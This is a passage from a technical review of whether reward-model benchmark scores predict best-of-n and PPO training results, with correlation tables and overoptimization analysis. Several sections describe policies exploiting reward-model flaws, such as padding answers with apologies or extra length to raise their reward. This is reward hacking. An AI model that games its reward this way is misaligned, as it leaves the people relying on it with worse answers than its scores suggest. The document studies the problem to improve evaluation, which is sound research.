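assuming that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere. With a third of the spread, 0.87 falls to 0.51.

Malik and colleagues published individual best-of-n results for 17 of their own models, along with the models' scores on five evaluations. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each set of scores and the best-of-n results.

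| Evaluation | All 17 models | Without the three weakest |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |

All five look excellent in the first column. The second column is more useful for choosing among decent models, but its estimates are rough because they are based on only 14 models. The true value behind the 0.65 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.88, so the table doesn't prove that human votes are the best predictor.

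Two models trained only on Skywork's preference data account for much of RewardBench 2's drop. They scored 67.1 and 65.8 on the benchmark but only 50.0 and 49.2 in best-of-n sampling, about the same as the 49.8 of a model that scored 41.4 on the benchmark. Among the other 12 models, RewardBench 2's correlation is 0.86.

The domain scores may explain this. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base model, the best reward model trained on Skywork's data scored 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, while the best one trained on the Tulu data scored 71.3 on Focus and 74.3 on Factuality. Skywork's data therefore raised the benchmark average by improving Focus, which the seven evaluations hardly test, and lowered Factuality, the domain that best predicted results on them. A developer who weighted the domains by relevance would have been less likely to overrate these two models.

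The two rankings agree more closely among the eight models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores, where the Spearman correlation with the best-of-n results is 0.90 and the first three places are identical. Those three models all use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as their base, so the agreement may partly reflect their better base model. None of the 17 models scores above 73, whereas the leading public models now score in the 80s. It is still unknown whether the order among those leaders predicts best-of-n results.

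### Does a best-of-n benchmark predict better than pairs?

RMB has both pairs of responses and 3,786 lists in which one winning response must outscore at least two others. Zhou and colleagues tested which format better predicts the results of best-of-5 sampling. Scalar reward models picked responses to prompts from MixEval and its harder version (mostly questions with known answers), Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and AdvBench (harmful requests). They then used the Spearman correlation to compare each benchmark's ranking of the reward models with the ranking by results.

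Both RMB formats correlated positively with best-of-n results, and the list format generally correlated more strongly than the pair format. RewardBench correlated poorly. The team matched the strength of the generators to the difficulty of each test, using models from ChatGLM3-6B to DeepSeek-V2.5. RMB's scores therefore had some predictive value even with strong generators, as long as the prompts were hard enough.

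The evidence for lists over pairs is weaker than it sounds. RMB's main table contains only eight scalar reward models, and the two formats rank them almost identically. On helpfulness, only Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-7B-Reward swap places, and they are adjacent in the ranking and 0.1 points apart in each format. On harmlessness, a different adjacent pair swaps.

One such swap among eight models can change a Spearman correlation by at most 0.17. If the downstream test used these eight models, lists cannot have a larger advantage than that within one of the two goals, and any smaller advantage depends on a near-tie. Lists spread the scores further apart, which makes the models easier to distinguish, but these results barely test whether lists also rank them better.

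### Benchmarks for particular kinds of request

How well a benchmark predicts best-of-n results can depend on the kind of request. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about the knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures. They used 20 reward models to pick from 16 responses on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge and answers. CARB's ranking correlated strongly with the results for several policies. M-RewardBench's ranking correlated only weakly; it covers the right languages, but its content is translated from RewardBench, a general benchmark.

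*Personalized RewardBench* reports a much weaker result for individual users' preferences. Its Spearman correlation with best-of-16 results was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of two rival test sets. The paper concludes that its benchmark predicts downstream results faithfully, but the comparison used only six reward models and a policy with half a billion parameters. With six models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking can change the correlation by up to 0.29, which is more than the benchmark's 0.17 lead over its rivals.

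### A better rank and a better answer

Correlations compare reward models with one another. They don't show whether using even the best one improves on the policy's ordinary answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, measured that improvement directly, with generators of up to 72 billion parameters. Each generator wrote ten responses per prompt. One was its greedy response, which it produces by always taking the most probable next token. The score for a judge or reward model was

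$$h = \frac{p_{\text{pick}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{greedy}}},$$

where the three $p$ values are the average results of the picks, of the greedy responses and of the best available responses. A score of 1 means perfect selection, 0 means no gain over the greedy response, and a negative score means that selection made the answers worse.

The best scalar reward model averaged only 0.11 and the best judge 0.18, compared with −0.19 for random selection. Most judges improved results on open-ended requests but made them worse on programming tasks. In mathematics, judges with about a tenth of the generator's parameters also made results worse on average, and no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer.

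RewardBench scores generally rose with these gains but understated how much larger judges helped. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic are about 4 points apart on RewardBench, but in selection the smaller one scored 0.04 and the larger one 0.18. This may be partly because RewardBench pairs responses from different generators, whose styles help a judge tell the responses apart.

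*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar gap between agreement and usefulness. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but its picks captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. Much of the agreement came from differences between prompts, such as some prompts getting poor answers from every model, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27.

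Benchmark accuracy avoids this problem because it only compares responses to the same prompt. But easy items can still raise a benchmark score, just as they raised the overall correlation in Landesberg's test. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses increased that correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the similar responses.

A score can be a fair guide to which judge is best even if it poorly predicts how much that judge will help. In a smaller test of five judges, ranking them by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by the share of the possible gain they captured, which ranged from 19% to 69%.

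### What changes as n grows

These studies drew between 4 and 16 responses per prompt in their main tests. None measured how the correlation with benchmark scores changes at larger $n$, and two effects push it in opposite directions.

More responses give a good reward model more to find. If each response is right with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ is right with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

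With $p = 0.1$, this is 34% for 4 responses and 99.5% for 50. Differences between reward models can therefore grow at first as the number of responses increases, which would make a benchmark's prediction easier to confirm.

But a longer list also makes rare mistakes more important. Suppose a reward model overrates one response in a hundred so badly that it scores that response above all the ordinary ones. With 4 responses to choose from, it picks an overrated one 4% of the time. With 16 it does so 15% of the time, with 64 it does so 47% of the time, and with 256 it does so 92% of the time. Another reward model that lacks this flaw but is slightly less accurate on ordinary responses could rank lower on a four-response benchmark and still give much better results at $n = 256$.

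*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says such errors take over at roughly 64 to 256 responses, after which accuracy levels off or falls. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) found that selection on hard prompts became less reliable as $n$ grew. This was a very small experiment with film reviews, in which a 270-million-parameter model wrote the text and a sentiment classifier stood in for human preference. Neither source compares reward models by benchmark score, so the correlation of 0.87 at 16 responses is weak evidence for a developer who plans to draw several hundred.

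## Do benchmark scores predict the result of training with a reward model?

Unlike best-of-n sampling, RLHF changes the policy, and the reward model has to score the responses the policy produces as it changes. A fixed benchmark may contain nothing like the later responses, so only experiments can show whether benchmark scores still predict the result of training.

### How a validation study works

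Studies of this question follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose several reward models and record their benchmark scores.
2. Train a copy of the same starting policy with each one, using the same prompts, algorithm and settings.
3. Grade the trained policies, using human votes, a language model judge, answer keys or a gold reward model.
4. Calculate how closely the grades follow the benchmark scores.

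Training is so expensive that many studies include only about ten reward models. Frick and colleagues trained nine policies and report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between the reward models' scores on their benchmark, PPE, and the policies' results. With so few policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.95.

The training recipe can also change the result. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a paper on training a family of Nvidia reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same seven-billion-parameter reward model to train the same policy under three recipes, which differed in how they averaged the loss and whether they limited extreme rewards. The policy's best score on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, was 46.6, 48.7 or 50.8, depending on the recipe. A study that used only one recipe could underrate this reward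 model by about four points compared with a rival that suited the recipe better.

Whether a reward model improves a policy also depends on the test used. When Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with their largest reward model, its Arena-Hard score rose from 70.0 to 90.1, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 70.8 to 50.1. They attribute the fall partly to the reward model's preference for qualities that people like, which can conflict with strict constraints.

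### Ten reward models made by flipping labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Xueru Wen and colleagues used a simulation to avoid the cost of human graders. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of the pairs for each model. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, or proxies. This gave 90 combinations from ten trained policies, because any reward model can grade any policy.

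Accuracy in this experiment is the share of RewardBench pairs that the proxy and the gold reward model put in the same order. For the downstream result, the team used a measure called the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{G(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - G(\pi_0)}{G(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - G(\pi_0)}$$

Here $G$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ are the policies optimized against the proxy and the gold reward model. Suppose the starting policy scores 1.0 and training directly on the gold reward model raises that to 3.0. If training on a proxy raises the score to 2.2, the ratio is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, so the policy achieved 60% of the gain from training on the gold reward model. If training on a proxy lowers the score to 0.8, the ratio is −0.1. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better.

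The team calculated the ratio for PPO without a KL penalty and for best-of-n sampling with 1,280 responses per prompt. The table shows how well accuracy predicted the ratio.

| Measure of agreement | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Kendall figures mean that choosing the more accurate of two of these reward models would give the better result about 83% of the time in best-of-n sampling and 73% of the time with PPO, compared with 50% for guessing.

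The mean reciprocal rank measures how well the most accurate proxy does. The score is 1 if that proxy produces the best policy, 1/2 if it produces the second-best, and so on. Picking one of nine proxies at random would average 0.31. The 0.52 for PPO is about the same as if the most accurate proxy always produced the second-best policy.

This setup should favour accuracy as a predictor, because all ten reward models share a base model and differ only in label noise, and the team took the benchmark and downstream prompts from the same set. In further tests, changing the prompts or responses used to measure accuracy also changed the correlation. The 90 combinations are much weaker evidence than 90 separate training runs, because they reuse the same ten policies.

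Wen and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point:

| KL penalty | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

With a moderate penalty, accuracy predicted the overall order of the policies better, probably because the policy's text stayed closer to its original responses. However, the most accurate reward model produced the best policy less often. The row without a penalty uses the same setting as the main experiment, but its Spearman correlation is 0.48 instead of the earlier 0.61, which gives a rough idea of how much these figures can vary.

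Simulated studies also can't show where the gold reward model's labels differ from what people want, only where a proxy differs from those labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiments.

### Similar accuracy, different overoptimization

Wen and colleagues then asked whether accuracy can predict overoptimization. They started from a simple model in which the proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise:

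$$r = r^{*} + z$$

If the gold score $r^{*}$ and the noise $z$ are independent and both follow a bell curve, with variances $\sigma_*^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$, then the average gold score of responses with a given proxy score is that proxy score multiplied by

$$d = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma_*^2 + \sigma_z^2},$$

with both scores measured from their averages. Optimization that raises the proxy's score by one point therefore raises the gold score by only $d$ points. Under the same assumptions, accuracy depends only on $d$:

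$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

| Accuracy of the proxy | Gain in gold score per point of proxy score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

If every error were of this kind, two reward models with the same accuracy would cause the same loss. True quality would also never decline, because $d$ is always positive.

The experimental results didn't match this account. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. When it was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for almost every proxy. Some proxies in the first case had similar accuracy to some in the second.

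Independent bell-curve noise can't produce such a decline, so the proxy's errors must be worse among the responses it scores highest, which are the ones optimization selects. Accuracy on ordinary pairs contains little information about those errors.

### Nine policies judged by people

Frick and colleagues used human votes to evaluate policies trained with different reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all of them. For each reward model, the team took the highest-scoring response to a prompt as the chosen one and a response from a randomly selected rank as the rejected one, using the same random ranks for every reward model. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO and entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024.

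The table shows the Arena scores and each reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes, both from *Preference Proxy Evaluations* by Frick, Li and colleagues.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 1189 |
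| None (starting policy) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the scores can't distinguish the last four policies from one another or from the starting policy. The best policy scored 38 points higher than the starting policy, which means people would prefer its answer about 55% of the time.

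Among these reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked first on RewardBench that same month, but the policy trained with it was no better than the starting policy.

The comparison favored PPE over RewardBench, though. The team picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which narrowed the range of RewardBench scores and made any correlation with them less reliable. PPE also benefited because its votes, most of the training prompts and the final graders all came from Chatbot Arena.

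Frick and colleagues scored reward models on PPE in many ways, and accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the Arena scores. How well a reward model reproduced the voters' ranking of 20 language models had almost no relation to the Arena scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reproduced that ranking best of the nine, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, although it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. Errors on single prompts can cancel out when a reward model ranks whole language models, but DPO trains on the reward model's individual choices.

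Among PPE's questions with checkable answers, those in mathematics best predicted the Arena scores. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the Arena scores better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. PPE's team suggests that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. But some of these patterns could be luck, because with nine policies, the best of 20 unrelated measures with no predictive value would typically show a correlation of about 0.6.

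Much of the result also depends on the two Athene reward models. Without them, the Pearson correlation between the accuracies and Arena scores in the table drops from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of the study's nine authors helped develop Athene. Voters didn't know which model had written an answer, so they couldn't favour Athene on purpose, but its developers' choices may suit Chatbot Arena's users better than other people.

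DPO also gives the policy less opportunity than PPO does to exploit a reward model's errors. In this study, each reward model scored only the starting policy's responses, once, before training began, so the policy had no chance to find new responses that the reward model overrates and move further towards them. The study is therefore good evidence about choosing training pairs but weaker evidence about full RLHF.

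### Larger reward models and longer answers

Wang and colleagues compared four reward models of different sizes in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained the reward models from Qwen2.5 models on 82,000 preference pairs, then used each one to train a copy of the same seven-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning.

| Size of reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 92.0 |
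| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

The largest reward model had the highest RewardBench score, and the policy trained with it had the best Arena-Hard result after the team adjusted for style, such as length and formatting. That policy also scored about three percentage points higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest than the policy trained with the smallest reward model. On programming tests, results differed by less than one point across reward models.

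The smallest reward model looked much better on Arena-Hard before the adjustment for style than after. During training, the policy trained with it earned higher rewards by writing longer and longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. The smallest model's RewardBench score of 92.0 did not predict this. The smallest model also needed extra measures to keep training stable, such as a KL penalty and limits on extreme rewards, that the largest model did not need.

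The team concluded that a low RewardBench score usually leads to a poor policy, but the highest score doesn't always lead to the best one. One reason is that most of the scores are above 90, where further gains may barely improve the policy. Another is that a reward model's particular weaknesses, such as a bias toward long responses, can matter more than a point or two on the benchmark. The 0.4-point gap between the two middle models is also within the benchmark's sampling error.

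Size and RewardBench score rose together in this comparison, so it can't separate their effects. A larger reward model may handle unfamiliar text better for reasons that RewardBench doesn't measure. The results still support the benchmark to some extent, because someone who picked the reward model with the top score would have picked the right one.

### A benchmark designed to track overoptimization

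In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied how to build a benchmark that better predicts training results. They worked mainly with mathematics, where responses can be judged against an answer key. They tested 14 reward models, including top entries from RewardBench and several process reward models, which rate each step of a solution.

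They first measured how strongly each reward model led to overoptimization. As a policy moves away from its starting point, one curve, $f(x)$, tracks the gain in true quality and another, $g(x)$, tracks the gain in the reward model's own score. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

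Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $k$ is the largest distance measured. If the area under the true curve is 4 and the area between the curves is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.25. A value of 0 means the reward model's score rises exactly as much as true quality does.

This measure correlated closely with the results of PPO, with an $r^2$ above 0.7. ($r^2$ is the square of the Pearson correlation, so 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84 in size.) But measuring $\gamma$ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 scored responses, so the team looked for a test that needed fewer responses and gave similar information. They compared 16 ways of building one from the same mathematics problems, six of which are shown in the table.

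| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from an early GPT-4, as in RewardBench | 0.03 |
| The human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| The human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| One GPT-4o solution in three styles | One GPT-4o error in three styles, as in RM-Bench | 0.41 |
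| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models, averaged over all pairs | 0.89 |

The RewardBench format did worst. Its human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, shorter than the solutions that models write, so a reward model can tell the chosen and rejected responses apart without checking the mathematics. GPT-4o's rewritten versions average 407 tokens, which is closer to the length of model-written solutions. Including errors from several models helped much more than rewriting one error in several styles.

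But tests that agreed more closely with $\gamma$ didn't always predict PPO results better. The best predictor had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with PPO results, while another test agreed very closely with $\gamma$, at about 0.9, but had an $r^2$ of only 0.74. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against designing a benchmark to fit any single measure, since $\gamma$ also depends on the training method and its settings.

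The scoring rule also mattered. Scores that required the chosen response to beat every rejected one predicted best-of-n results well, but scores averaged over all pairs predicted PPO results better. RewardBench 2 uses the stricter rule in five of its six domains, so giving partial credit might help its scores predict training results. No study has tested this on RewardBench 2.

These are the strongest results in favour of benchmarks, but the test conditions made good results more likely. The tests and part of the downstream evaluation used the same 500 mathematics problems, and choosing the best of 16 designs after seeing the results tends to overstate how well that design performs. Some of the same researchers had reported a similar pattern in October 2024, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. Scores on their RewardMATH benchmark, which compares one correct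 solution with several wrong ones, correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores correlated weakly.

### Weaker results, and what might explain them

The evidence is weaker for tasks without an answer key. *Personalized RewardBench* had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two other benchmarks. On a second measure of agreement, which puts most weight on the top of the ranking, it scored 0.93, but the other two scored 0.70 and 0.66 even though their Spearman correlations were close to zero. A high score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark predicts PPO results well.

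For generative judges, the reasons given for a verdict may also matter. Lai and colleagues found that the share of correct verdicts only weakly predicted RLHF results, but that a stricter score, which also required a sound rationale, had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with those results on one dataset.

Some of the correlations are weak because the reward models being compared are similar in quality. Wen and colleagues made one set of reward models from base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another by training on different amounts of the same data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for the second set, possibly because its models were similar in accuracy. Larger differences are easier to detect. For example, in the Skywork training results described earlier, both V2 reward models produced better policies than both older ones, whichever starting policy the team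 used.

Benchmark scores can be poor predictors of training results even when they vary widely between reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose 13 reward models with very different RewardBench 2 scores. They found that several versions of accuracy all had correlations below 0.4 with the gain from training, some of them negative. Their policies had at most three billion parameters, and their main tests used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preference, so the result may not carry over to larger policies or human graders.

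## Does it matter that the test responses do not come from the policy being trained?

A benchmark's responses come from a fixed pool of language models. In RLHF, the reward model scores the responses of one policy, which may write quite differently from the models in the pool.

The difference between the test responses and the policy's own responses can grow during training, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If few test responses contain apologies, this flaw hardly affects the benchmark score, but a policy in training can learn to apologize in most of its answers.

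A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy with the highest possible reward after the penalty is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses contain an apology, and an apology adds 0.25 points to a response's score. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of an apology rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so the fully optimized policy would apologize in 60% of its responses.

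Suppose also that this reward model ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 20% of pairs in which one response apologizes. Its accuracy is 94% when 1% of the pairs involve an apology and 50% when 60% of them do. Training usually stops before the policy reaches this optimum, but the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark built from other models' responses would stay at 94% however far the policy had moved.

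### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with PPO results. They used 17 of their own reward models to train copies of Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that wrote the responses in their best-of-n experiment. The training prompts came from the Tulu preference data, which most of these reward models had also learned from. They graded each policy on nine tasks and reported the score of its best checkpoint across several training settings. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

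| | Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
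| 6 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels swapped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels swapped | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels swapped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
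| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Models 1 to 9 match the policy in that they use a Tulu base and were trained on data that includes the Tulu prompts. Their benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but training with any of them gave about the same result, between 59.5 and 60.7. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model, scores 60.3.

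The differences among these nine results are probably noise. Models 4 and 7 have the same base, data, learning rate and number of training passes, yet their PPO results differ by 0.8 points, which is most of the nine models' range. The best policy came from model 8, which ranks second to last among the nine on the benchmark.

Models 13 to 15 have the three highest benchmark scores and the three best results in best-of-n sampling, but the policies trained with them in PPO scored only 54.5 to 56.4. Model 13, the top scorer on the benchmark, improved the policy by 0.4 points, while the matched models improved it by about six. Model 11, which learned from swapped labels and scored 22.1 on the benchmark, had almost the same PPO result as model 13.

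### What the correlations hide

Malik and colleagues published the individual scores but no single correlation for the PPO results. Calculated from their table, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, is −0.04.

Model 12 explains the difference. Its benchmark score is 50 points below average and its PPO result is 19 points below average, and it supplies 86% of the sum in the numerator of the Pearson correlation. Without it, the Pearson correlation is 0.21 and the Spearman correlation is −0.25. Removing all three models trained on swapped labels gives a Spearman correlation of −0.72, so a developer choosing among the remaining 14 would have done better by reversing the ranking.

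The benchmark scores do identify the three reward models trained on swapped labels as poor choices. Among the other matched models, a higher score made no visible difference. The strong negative correlation comes from ranking matched and mismatched models together, and it could be much weaker or absent with a different mix of models.

Other benchmarks fared about as badly. The table gives Spearman correlations across all 17 models, again calculated from the published scores.

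| Measure | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.18 |
| Best-of-n results | 0.13 |
| RM-Bench | 0.07 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.02 |
| RewardBench 2 | −0.04 |
| RewardBench | −0.07 |

For comparison, the Spearman correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results is 0.79.

The best-of-n row is the most informative here because every response in that experiment came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy that PPO then trained. The reward models that chose best among those responses were still the wrong ones to train the policy with. The two experiments used different prompts, so this isn't a perfect test, but it suggests that sampling fresh responses from the starting policy wouldn't have fixed the benchmark.

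### How much does the reward model's base matter?

Malik and colleagues call models 1 to 12 "on-policy" because the reward model and the policy share a lineage, meaning that they descend from the same trained model. The term does not refer to where the benchmark's responses came from. The researchers conclude that a reward model from another lineage can make training much less effective.

Some of the models differ only in their base, which allows a cleaner comparison. Models 4, 7 and 15 were trained on the Tulu data with the same settings. The two with a Tulu base led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3, and the one with a Llama Instruct base led to 56.4. Models 2, 13 and 14 were trained on both datasets, again with the same settings. The one with a Tulu base led to 60.4, and the two with a Llama Instruct base led to 54.5 and 55.8. Switching from a Tulu base to a Llama Instruct base therefore lowered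 the score by between three and six points.

The choice of data had a smaller effect. Model 17 has the same base and settings as models 2, 4 and 7 but was trained only on Skywork's data, so its training didn't include the Tulu prompts. Its PPO result was 1.0 to 1.9 points lower than theirs. Skywork's data also differs from Tulu's in its responses and labels, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

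The size of the lineage effect is surprising because the two bases, Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, started from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues did not test reward models from more distant families, because they used only models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy.

They also didn't establish why lineage matters. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among Tulu's responses in best-of-n sampling, so they probably didn't misjudge Tulu's initial writing, even though reward models slightly favour text from their own family. The problem probably appeared only as PPO changed the policy. The scale of the scores is another possible cause, because a reward model with widely spread scores weakens the effect of a fixed KL penalty. The team repeated these runs with a penalty of 0.0325 instead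 of 0.05 and found the same gap, but this doesn't show whether a higher penalty would have helped.

### Evidence against a general rule about lineage

Other training results don't show the same pattern. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments described earlier, the Llama-based reward model Skywork 8B v0.2 lowered a Llama policy's score but raised a Qwen policy's. The best reward model for the Qwen policy was also built on Llama.

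Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with 13 reward models, including two of similar size from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The table shows how much training with each raised the average score of the policy's responses. The scores come from ArmoRM, which stands in for human preference. The gains are comparable only within a row.

| Policy | Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model built on Qwen3 8B |
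|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.238 | 0.281 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.362 | 0.389 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | 0.213 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 2.179 | 2.214 |

The Qwen-based reward model did slightly better with every policy, including both Llama policies, so a shared model family gave no consistent advantage. This doesn't refute the Tulu result, because sharing a family is a looser relationship than sharing a particular fine-tuned model, and the two studies used different algorithms and graders.

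The same experiments show how much the result can depend on the policy in other ways. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models for the OLMo policy, 0.281, but lowered the score of the smaller Llama policy by 1.945. A GPT-4 model preferred that Llama policy's answers after training to its answers before training in only 0.9% of cases. A benchmark that gives InternLM2-1.8B-Reward a single score could not have predicted both outcomes.

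### Testing on the policy's own responses

Wen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a benchmark predicts the results of optimization better when its responses come from the policy being trained. Their policy was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and they used the ten reward models from the previous section, which had different shares of flipped labels. They built several versions of the test set, each with responses from a single language model, and measured how well accuracy on each version predicted those results.

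| Source of the test responses | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the policy's own model) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Responses from the policy's own model gave the highest correlation for PPO, but it was only 0.04 higher than with the original responses, about the size of the reported uncertainty. For best-of-n sampling, they gave the lowest correlation. Qwen2's responses did best for PPO on a second measure, the rank of the policy produced by the most accurate reward model. Sampling from the policy therefore brought no consistent benefit.

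The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The team sampled many responses to each prompt, ranked them by the gold reward model's score and divided them into bands. They then built test sets that took the chosen and rejected responses from different bands. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicted results best when the chosen response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it did so when the chosen response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle.

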